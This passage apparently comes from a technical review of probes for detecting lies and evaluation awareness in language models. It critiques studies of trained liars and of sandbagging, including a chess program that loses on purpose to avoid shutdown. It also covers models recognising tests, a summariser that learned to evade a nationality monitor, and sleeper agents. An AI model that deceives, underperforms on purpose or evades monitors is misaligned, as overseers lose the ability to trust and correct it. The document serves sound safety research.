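The other two datasets come from models that researchers fine-tuned to lie. One model denies knowing the user's gender, and the benchmark's probe scores 0.45 on its replies. The second model gives false answers when a trigger appears.

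The kinds of lie a probe detects can depend on the layer it reads. The layer-20 results suggest that a probe fitted on instructed lies finds the lies that a prompt encourages and misses the rest. The layer-40 results don't fit that pattern, because the same recipe ranks denials of hazardous knowledge well but ranks honest responses above deceptive ones on insider trading. Anyone who had tested only one layer would have drawn a confident conclusion about which kinds of lie are hard to detect, and results from the other layer would have contradicted it.

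Wording may explain the AUROC of 0.12. Of the 139 lies in the Knowledge Report dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that a rule flagging every denial would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that happened to score denials below claims of knowledge would therefore get about 0.08, whether or not it detected other kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues, who found similar inversions on Mistral, conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. The difference in wording is a simpler explanation, which they didn't rule out.

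High scores on this dataset need the same caution. When Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", 78 of them lies and 112 honest, the layer-40 probe scored 0.779 instead of 0.936. Even 0.779 isn't far above chance in practice, because 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733 on the same replies.

To measure transfer more generally, they fitted a probe on each of Llama's five datasets and on the instruction pairs, then tested each probe on the other five sets. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the probe's own kind of data and 0.732 on the others. Six of the 30 transfers scored below 0.5.

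Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used Liars' Bench to simulate auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. On kinds of lie the probes were trained on, most of the benefit came from access to a single hidden layer. On other kinds, access to more layers did not always help, though larger probes did.

### One probe for each kind of deception

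If one probe can't find every lie, a developer could fit several. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using a published taxonomy of 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and partial truth. For each kind, they wrote an honest instruction and a deceptive one, ran the same factual statements under both, and fitted a probe to tell the two conditions apart. They also made seven control pairs for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking or being ignorant.

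Across ten test datasets, a probe with a generic pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a set of lies about known facts, where the generic probe scored 0.374 and the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The generic probe seemed to do poorly partly because it flagged honest answers from a model playing a role that called for a lie. For example, it flagged a truthful answer from a model acting as a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation.

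The 0.797 overstates what a developer would get, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data they report scores on. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. When they generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance. So matching helps, though not reliably. Matched probes also score well below probes fitted directly on each test dataset, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

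They also measured how closely the probes' scores agree across all the test replies. If every probe had found the same feature, the correlations would be close to 1. If each had found its own, they would be close to 0. The results were in between:

| Probes | Average correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
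| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | No close relatives |

The seven control probes formed their own group, which counts against the idea that the deception probes agree only because they share a method. However, the correlations don't show why the probes in a group agree. They could be detecting the same feature of deception or wrongly flagging the same innocent replies, such as fiction. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they fear and fit probes for those. This is reasonable for known threats, but it doesn't help with kinds of deception that no one anticipated.

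### Probes and changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) makes the most optimistic case for training probes on more varied data. Kumar asked four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model 1,000 factual questions, each once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. Linear probes separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. When Kumar added a second instruction, such as to answer like a pirate or with heavy sarcasm, the average AUROC across eight styles fell to between 0.609 and 0.759 for the three smaller models and to 0.485 for the largest.

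In a second experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. It scored 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. He concludes that the collapse was due entirely to narrow training data.

His own comparison probes don't support such a strong conclusion. The second experiment includes probes fitted only on plain answers, and these did much better than the equivalent probes in the first experiment:

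| Average AUROC on the four held-out styles | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on plain answers, first experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Fitted on plain answers, second experiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Fitted on plain answers and four other styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For the 27B model, Kumar attributes the difference between the two experiments to a change of layer, from 27 to 34. The new layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and the varied styles raised the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.98. That gain is still worthwhile because it removes about three-quarters of the remaining ranking errors.

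The held-out styles are also probably not a real change of distribution. Every test prompt still contains "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", followed by a style request, and the questions come from the original set. A probe could do well by detecting which instruction the model had received. Kumar's results suggest that his probe does this, because 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive replies contain the correct answer, and the probe scores them as highly as the successful lies. He acknowledges that it may be recognising the instruction. The styles test whether a probe can ignore how a reply sounds, which a useful monitor must also do, but they don't test it on a new reason for lying.

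When Kumar changed the reason for lying, the probes mostly failed. On the largest model, the probe fitted on the factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play deception and 0.147 on a set in which the model contradicts its own belief. Choosing the layer to suit the target did not help on average. The size of the failure is uncertain, because the six transfer scores he lists for this model average 0.42, while his summary gives 0.60 for what should be the same test. He reports results for the style-trained probes only on styled versions of the factual questions, so it is unknown whether training on varied styles helps with a different kind of lie.

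### Fine-tuned lie detectors

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a more powerful detector than a linear probe in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned the language model itself to read a transcript and answer whether it had lied. A fine-tuned model can combine information in ways that a probe's weighted sum of activations can't, so it is harder to blame a failure on the simplicity of the detector.

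Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one, a chess program loses points on purpose because a high rating would get it shut down. In another, a model picks an answer marked with a star and then gives a justification that doesn't mention the star. Many earlier detectors had learned from off-policy lies, which the tested model had not written itself. To test whether this explained earlier failures, Hopkins and colleagues elicited on-policy lies from the models.

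Gemma 3 detectors were fine-tuned on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. On the types they were trained on, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not help with new types. Off-policy training data therefore can't fully explain the weak performance on new types. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, so most of the lies were recognisable from the transcript.

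Detectors transferred only between settings that looked alike. Those trained on a model's claims that it could not handle ASCII text transferred well to deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claim of inability, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

The labels are a serious weakness. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies by automatic signs, such as whether the model changed its answer under pressure. They then had GPT-5 review the examples with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own. Many of the original "lies" were probably random changes of answer. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

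Label errors on that scale could alone have produced the result. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 − e, so errors in a quarter of the labels would limit it to 0.75. But Hopkins and colleagues used the revised labels in their main experiments, and the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types. Unless the detectors had memorised the examples, at most about 5% of the labels for those types can be wrong at random.

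Systematic errors in the labels are harder to exclude, because a detector can learn them. If the labels count every answer from a public-relations persona as a lie, a detector that recognises personas will do well on that type of lie and badly on others. Two of the three explanations that Hopkins and colleagues offer involve systematic errors. Some of the behaviours may be reflexes rather than lies, and a role may change what the model believes. The third explanation is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, so a model that followed the star without registering it would have nothing to report.

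### Narrow data or no single feature

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a model can have a general direction for truthfulness as well as separate directions for particular domains. If so, probes should transfer broadly in some cases and fail badly in others, depending on the domains involved. The paper also suggests that a general direction may be just the sum of several specific ones.

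Suppose each of four kinds of lie has its own direction at right angles to the others, and a probe fitted on any one kind scores 0.99 on it. Adding the four directions gives a vector twice as long as each one, which halves the signal for each kind relative to the noise. By the AUROC formula from the two-feature example, the combined probe would score Φ(2.33 / 2), or about 0.88, on all four kinds. It would look like a general deception detector, but it would score 0.5, no better than chance, on a fifth kind whose direction is also at right angles to the others.

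High scores across many kinds of lie are therefore weak evidence of a single feature if all those kinds were in the fit set. The informative experiments widen the fit set and test on something left out of it:

| Study | Change to the fit set | Test data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Four styles added | Other styles, same instructions | AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Five datasets instead of one | The dataset left out | Rises from 0.732 to 0.850 |
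| Al Zami and colleagues | Llama's own lies instead of instruction pairs | Five Liars' Bench datasets | Rises from 0.778 to 0.878 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Fabrications, omissions and exaggerations mixed | Four Liars' Bench datasets | The mixture is never the best option |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Several lie types combined | Other lie types | No improvement |

The second row is the best evidence that narrow training data causes poor transfer, because the probe had no examples from the dataset on which it was tested. It doesn't prove that the kinds of lie share one feature, because a probe trained on more datasets is also more likely to have seen one similar to the dataset left out. Liars' Bench has several similar datasets, including two built on hazardous questions and one of instructed lies that closely resembles the instruction pairs. The successful transfers that Hopkins and colleagues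 found were also between similar datasets. A fairer test would leave out a whole group of similar datasets at once.

The evidence against a single deception feature is also too weak to support some of the conclusions drawn from it. Kumar rejects a single deception direction partly because a probe limited to the first principal component, which is just the direction along which the activations vary most, scored only 0.61–0.80. But his ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. His probes' failure to transfer between datasets supports the claim better, although a probe that learned the wrong direction from narrow data would fail in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues show that fine-tuning on more types of lie doesn't produce a general detector, but they didn't examine activations, so their result is little evidence about which features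 a model contains.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to find a general direction without using any lies from the benchmark. They had Llama answer workplace questions in deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and in honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of role. This direction averaged 0.916 across the datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes fitted on a single dataset. It also did better on Mistral and Gemma, but worse on Qwen, at 0.453 against 0.559. They had added some of the roles after seeing earlier probes fail on the denials of hazardous knowledge, so that dataset was not a blind test. In a 2026 lie-detection competition, an ordinary probe fitted on instruction pairs would have scored higher than this direction.

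One of their comparisons makes even the success on Llama hard to interpret. They built another direction from flattering roles, such as a cheerleader and a yes man, and blunt ones, such as a critic, none of which was meant to be deceptive. When they left out the denials of hazardous knowledge, this direction averaged 0.936, the highest of any detector they compared. The direction built from deceptive roles averaged 0.917. Lying and flattery may share a feature inside the model, or the benchmark's lies may have an agreeable tone that its honest replies lack.

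## Evaluation-awareness probes and the format of the prompt

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, would let a deceptive model behave well only when it is being tested. Asking the model doesn't work well, because the question "Is this a test?" already suggests the answer. A probe avoids the question, but training one requires examples of tests and of real use, which usually look different. Many tests consist of multiple-choice questions and tidy word problems, while users write loosely worded requests. A probe can therefore score highly by detecting the format of exam questions.

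### Six fit sets and one test set

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluation awareness in the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They fitted difference-of-means probes on the activations at the model's answer to a two-option question. They relied most on a fit set called Simple Contrastive, whose questions ask whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with "yes" as the positive example and "no" as the negative one. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto the probe direction and took the average.

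Six fit sets and 80 layers gave 480 probes. The test prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as coming from testing or from deployment. For each fit set, Nguyen and colleagues report the layer that did best on these same prompts. The four best fit sets were:

| Fit set | Examples | What the two answers contrast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, correct choice | 280 | Right and wrong answers about where a prompt came from | 0.829 |
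| Simple Contrastive | 203 | "I am being tested" and "I am not" | 0.816 |
| Truthful Statements | 612 | Answers to true-or-false questions about facts | 0.795 |
| Theory of Mind vs ShareGPT | 538 | A textbook reasoning problem and a real user's request | 0.794 |

The other two fit sets did worse, with the lowest AUROC at 0.642.

Two of the three best probes were trained on data that doesn't contrast tests with real use. The top probe was trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, whether the right answer was "testing" or "deployment". It also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The Truthful Statements probe was trained on questions about things like cells, and its score came within about 0.02 of that of the probe trained on questions about being tested. These probes may do well because they respond to text that has a right answer,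 which benchmark questions usually have and a request for a travel guide doesn't.

Nguyen and colleagues checked for simpler explanations. Classifying the prompts by length gave an AUROC of 0.584, counting special characters gave 0.598, and random directions gave 0.517. They concluded that the Simple Contrastive probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness instead of spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because the baselines show only that neither length nor special characters alone can explain the probe's 0.816. They don't test answer options, exam wording or subject matter. Among the prompts with the most extreme scores, the researchers found that the test-like ones often had more structure. The probe also mistook some ordinary requests for tests, including one to find the non-repeating elements in an array.

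They then applied the Simple Contrastive probe to four datasets that other researchers use to test models for deception, with the threshold that worked best on the Situational Awareness prompts:

| Dataset | Prompts | Typical prompt | Scored as test-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading | 1,494 | Long transcript of a trading agent that has acted on a tip | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 1,000 | Instruction to hide a skill, then a four-option question | 94.2% |
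| Role-play | 371 | Short scenario with a reason to lie | 80.59% |
| AI Liar | 270 | Brief scenario that rewards the model for misleading someone | 37.04% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models may already recognise many deception tests as artificial. That would be a serious problem for the deception probes in the previous section, because several were tested on the same scenarios. But a probe with a fixed threshold can produce such percentages even if the model doesn't recognise the test. In the two-feature example, a probe flagged 90% of the harmless texts once every text had the surface feature. The 1,494 positive results on the insider-trading prompts are also closer to one observation than to 1,494 separate ones, because the prompts all share one scenario.

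One comparison, within the insider-trading and sandbagging sets, holds the scenario fixed. There, conversations in which the assistant had acted deceptively tended to score as more test-like than honest ones. Exam format can't easily explain that difference, but it could arise if the probe partly tracks false answers.

### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its layout, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Her two-factor design varies context (whether a prompt comes from a test or from someone who wants help) and format (whether it has a benchmark's fixed layout or is free text).

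| | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Exam, science and maths questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free text | Opening turns from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

She built and used these cells as follows:

1. She matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user messages. The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user message only 113. She sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.
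2. She had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sort the user messages by the reasoning they required and set aside those that fitted none of the three benchmarks.
3. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the remaining messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. Its instructions were to keep the user's intent and not to mention evaluation.
4. She removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in by mistake.
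5. She fitted a logistic-regression probe to separate the original benchmark questions from the original user messages, as earlier studies typically do, and applied it to the other two cells.

She also fitted a second probe on all four cells. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Fit set | Benchmark questions | MuTual turns | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
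|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the prompt's format in both new cells. It classified nearly all the rewritten user messages as tests and none of the conversational test prompts. The results barely changed across layers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in a formal, academic tone but kept them as free text, the probe classified about 0% of them as tests, so formal language alone did not produce that classification.

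The cleaning in step 4 raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe labelled "evaluation" from 55–70% to 94–95%, a surprisingly large increase. The probe reads only the last token, so how a prompt ends may matter more than its overall layout. A rewrite with a filled-in answer ends differently from a benchmark question with the answer left blank.

The 94.5% figure counts as an error under the labels, but the guess isn't obviously a bad one. Someone given a bare question with four options would also suspect a test, and nothing in the rewritten text shows that a user once asked for help. The opening turn of a MuTual dialogue has the opposite problem, because it may contain little that suggests a test. Devbunova calls this cell a proxy. Her experiment shows convincingly that the standard probe follows format, but it can't show whether the model would recognise a test from better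 evidence.

The model itself may also rely on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and also asked most of them to classify the prompts in Devbunova's data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model she had probed, got an AUROC of 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. It was right on over 90% of the original benchmark questions and almost none of the rewritten user messages. The best model reached only 0.622. A probe that follows format could therefore predict a small model's answers fairly accurately but still be a poor guide to whether a stronger model has noticed a realistic test.

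### Whether training on all four cells repairs the probe

The second probe was fit on data in which format no longer predicts the label, and its error on rewritten user messages is 7.2%, down from 94.5%. Devbunova concludes that the probe has learned the underlying concept. However, she tested it on a random fifth of the same four datasets, so it could have learned which dataset each prompt came from.

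The probe could have used several differences between the prompts. The MuTual turns are shorter than the prompts in the other cells, because the length matching covered only the benchmark questions and the user messages. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-style deployment prompts but none of the benchmark-style test prompts. Its rewrites also keep the users' topics, which differ from those of school exams.

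A linear probe can easily learn this shortcut. If each dataset forms a tight cluster of activations and the four cluster centres don't lie in one plane, a weighted sum can separate any two clusters from the other two, whatever the labels mean. This suggests an easy control, similar in spirit to Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Four datasets can form two pairs in three ways: by context, by format, or diagonally. The diagonal pairing can serve as the control because it groups benchmark questions with original user messages, and MuTual turns with rewritten messages, which corresponds to no concept of interest.

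If activations differed only by a fixed shift for context and another for format, the four centres would form a parallelogram, and no linear probe could cleanly separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. A probe that did separate them would show that the datasets have distinguishing features beyond these two shifts. The 7.2% error would then be weak evidence that the repaired probe had learned context.

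New test cells would give a more direct answer:

| New test prompts | Correct label | A probe that learned context | A probe that learned the four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tests from a source other than MuTual, which human readers recognise as tests | Evaluation | Flags them | Misses many |
| Multiple-choice questions that real users pasted into a chat, with signs that they wanted help | Deployment | Leaves them alone | Flags many |
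| Benchmark questions that DeepSeek-V3 has reworded in the same format | Evaluation | Flags them | Misses many |

The conversational tests matter most because MuTual is the only source behind the 100% figure. Human readers should choose these prompts so that each contains some evidence, besides its origin, that it is a test. The reworded benchmark questions would separately check whether the probe detects DeepSeek-V3's writing. A reviewer could use the same format swaps as a control when testing a developer's probe.

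Devbunova's appendix nearly supplies the conversational cell. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. These prompts come from tests but have no exam layout, and neither probe was fitted on them. The repaired probe labelled none of them "evaluation". She takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors, but it is also evidence against the repair. The result isn't decisive, because a blunt harmful request could easily come from a real user. Still, MuTual openings also give little sign of a test, and the probe labelled all of them "evaluation". If the probe had learned to recognise MuTual rather than tests in general, that would explain both results.

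Nayan and colleagues instead fitted probes for ten Gemma models on questions about being tested and applied them to Devbunova's data, so the probes could not learn her four sources. The best layers had AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.752. With cells of equal size, a probe that followed only format would score 0.5, so these scores suggest that the probes detect something other than format. But these are again the layers that scored best on the test data, and the average over all layers was between 0.459 and 0.601. The best layer was the 2nd in one 12-billion-parameter model and the 47th in its instruction-tuned version. Even a real effect could come from the length or style of the MuTual turns, because a single AUROC pools all the cells.

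They also report that a logistic-regression probe on Gemma 2 9B kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they rewrote the Situational Awareness prompts, even though the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. They infer that the internal signal doesn't depend on format, but the three rewrites behind this figure don't test that. One adds an instruction to answer in a structured data format, and the other two add an opening paragraph saying that the assistant is being tested. Each rewrite makes the same addition to every prompt, so any difference in format between test and deployment prompts remains. If the addition shifts both classes by the same amount, the AUROC cannot change.

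### Larger models

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) claim in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law, growing as a fixed power of the number of parameters. They report results for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a probe at every layer using Nguyen and colleagues' 203 questions about being tested, and scored the probes on the Situational Awareness prompts.

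The format problem applies directly to this claim. If larger models separate exam-style text from chat more cleanly along the probe's direction, the curve will rise whether or not they are better at recognising tests. Chaudhary and colleagues did not vary format independently of context, so their data can't separate these two explanations. They did find that changing the chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's message, substantially lowered the peak score of a 20-billion-parameter model, which shows that format can affect the score even when model size is fixed.

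Other choices also weaken the evidence for the trend. The researchers measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, so a probe that ranks the classes backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, counts as much as one that ranks them correctly, with 0.8. They also left Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing unusual patterns across layers and possible contamination with benchmark data, but those models also failed to show the expected increase with size.

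Nayan and colleagues used the same probing method on part of the same dataset, which allows a rough check. The table gives the best-layer AUROC for instruction-tuned models, with Qwen3 in its non-thinking mode:

| Family | Smallest to largest model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 0.687, 0.707 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 0.860, 0.696, 0.718 |
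| Qwen2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 |

Probe scores rise clearly with model size in Gemma 3, which supplies much of the evidence for the original trend, but they rise little or not at all in the other families. The highest score is for a one-billion-parameter model, and it exceeds the 0.816 that the same kind of probe reached on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so the results don't rule out growth at larger sizes, but they make a general power law hard to believe. The models' own answers on chat transcripts improved by only about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning made a bigger difference, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family.

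### Matched pairs

A builder can also remove format differences from the fit set by using contrast pairs that differ only in the cue for a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 such pairs from earlier work. The two texts in each pair share a task, but one addresses "a real user" and the other "an AI evaluator". The probe is again a difference of means, taken at the last token, but with the sign reversed so that a high score indicates deployment.

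In the two-feature example, pairs like these would differ by 1 unit on the concept and 0 on the surface feature. The difference of means would be w = (1, 0), the probe that scores 0.76 on all three kinds of test data. Matching therefore keeps the probe from learning a format shortcut from the builder's examples. It can't ensure that the model stores "evaluator" and "exam question" separately, because a model trained on a lot of text about evaluations might activate some of the same features for both.

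Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The positive test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, and the negative ones came from WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT. At its best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in every model, while random directions scored near 0.5. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of test prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe because it was fitted on matched data.

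That argument is incomplete because only the fit set was matched, not the test set. MASK prompts often assign the model a role and tell it what to conceal, which ordinary users seldom do. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, as the sleeper-agent probe showed. A fairer comparison would use directions from 16 matched pairs about something irrelevant, such as whether the model is talking to a nurse or a teacher. If those directions also separated MASK from WildChat, the content of the evaluator pairs would explain little of the separation.

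In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron, one of the six models, the AUROC on MASK fell to about 0.3 in the middle and late layers when Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens. With a threshold calibrated on maths and trivia benchmarks, accuracy in those layers was below chance. The researchers conclude that the direction separates the prompts, but that its sign depends on the benchmark. This is a reason to doubt that the probe measures whether the model thinks it is being tested, because such a measure should not put one benchmark on the "test" side and another on the "real use" side.

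They also checked whether the probe's score on a MASK prompt predicts that the model will mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models the probe's peak correlation was lower than that of random directions. This is only mild evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign of such awareness, which left little to predict, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

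Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations and looking for a change in behaviour, which gives some evidence about whether the model uses that direction. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards the evaluator side, its average score for remarks about being tested rose by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction evidently affects what the model talks about, which is unsurprising because it was built from texts that mention an AI evaluator.

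Nguyen and colleagues looked for an effect on performance instead. They told Llama to answer badly because it was being tested for dangerous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a note saying that the model was now deployed recovered 83%. The model was clearly responding to the claim that it was being tested, but Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it doesn't use the representations the probes detect when it underperforms on this test.

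Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Without steering, the model distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.676. Steering towards "evaluation" lowered this to 0.552, while a random vector left it at 0.685. In the opposite direction, however, the random vector lowered the AUROC almost as much as the learned one, to 0.608 compared with 0.601. The causal evidence is therefore weaker than suggested by their summary, which describes the random controls as reproducing none of the effects.

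### Why two studies disagree about safety prompts

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the probe classified between 37% and 100% of prompts as test-like, depending on the deception dataset. In Devbunova's study, neither probe flagged any of the 920 harmful requests. The two studies measured largely different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other, even though both sets of prompts come from safety benchmarks.

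| | Nguyen and colleagues | Devbunova |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts | Scenarios, transcripts and four-option questions | Free-form harmful requests |
| Model | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Fit set | Yes-or-no questions about being tested | Benchmark questions and user messages, or all four cells |
| What the probe reads | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| Threshold | Chosen on the Situational Awareness prompts | Logistic regression's own cut-off |

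The difference in prompts may be enough to explain the disagreement. The sandbagging prompts contain benchmark-style questions with four options, and 94.2% of them scored as test-like. AI Liar consists of brief scenarios in ordinary prose, and 37.04% of those scored as test-like. Harmful requests have even less structure, and Devbunova's probes flagged none of them. The insider-trading transcripts are not exam questions, but they are long and follow a fixed template. Format can't explain every result, since 80.59% of the role-play scenarios scored as test-like even though they also lack an exam layout.

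Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar scored low because its prompts are concise and resemble real situations, but their own example makes this doubtful. It tells the model that it is a doctor AI that badly needs a high reward, and that it will get one if the patient chooses the less successful treatment. Few people would mistake that for a real consultation, so a probe that detects when a model recognizes a test should flag it more often than a plausible request.

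Running both probes on both sets of prompts in the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Rewriting the harmful requests as four-option questions, and the sandbagging questions as free text, would then test whether format explains the disagreement. If the scores changed with the format, both studies' percentages would be weak evidence about whether models recognize safety tests.

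## Whether the deceptive examples are really deception

A model that recognises a scenario as invented may say something false without trying to mislead anyone. If a test set labels that reply deceptive, a probe that correctly doesn't flag it gets a lower score. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the standard examples for testing deception detectors are open to this kind of doubt, and that the shortage of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to progress. They concentrate on strategic deception because developers can find and train away other misleading habits, such as flattery, by watching what a model does.

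Researchers who label a reply as strategic deception make three claims, each of which can be wrong: that the model gave the reply to influence someone's beliefs, that it meant to mislead a real person, and that it didn't believe the reply itself.

### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animal behaviour:

| Level | What causes the false belief | Animal or human example | Example in AI |
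|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A fixed feature of the deceiver | A stick insect's body | An image generator trained to fool another network |
| Conditioned | An innate or learned response to a cue | An opossum playing dead | A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly if the user is called Alice |
| Complex or tactical | An action chosen for its effect on what someone believes | A poker player's bluff | A model that fails a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed |

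Only the last level is strategic, but researchers often can't distinguish it from a conditioned response using a single transcript. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet. We can test this by changing the owner's beliefs and keeping everything else the same. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, its behaviour is probably conditioned. Researchers can run the same counterfactual test on a model by changing what the prompt implies about the person being deceived. A model that still gives Alice wrong answers after learning that she has the answer key is probably responding to her name.

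The test can be hard to apply. In one published experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this or only picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say further investigation is needed to tell. Until then, it is unclear whether a deception probe should flag the summaries. Sleeper agents raise the same problem, since their trained switch in behaviour may be a reflex.

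Researchers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions fairly easily because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so a single action by the model fits many combinations of belief and goal.

### Playing a part

Researchers built the MASK benchmark to compare how often different models lie when pressured to contradict what they believe. Others have since used it to test lie detectors, which requires correct labels on individual replies.

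In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a short piece of fiction in which it described its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK's procedure would count this reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought the situation was real, and compare it to an author writing false things for readers who know they are fiction.

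They then asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see each MASK system prompt in deployment, and asked the same about prompts written by real developers. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones, and larger, newer models were generally more sceptical. Because asking about plausibility can make a model suspicious, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. Neither result shows whether a model judges a prompt unrealistic while replying to it. Gemini's stage directions are more direct evidence, because it wrote them without being asked about realism.

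The same objection applies to the insider-trading scenario. The model deceives its manager within the story, but it may not be trying to deceive the person who wrote the prompt.

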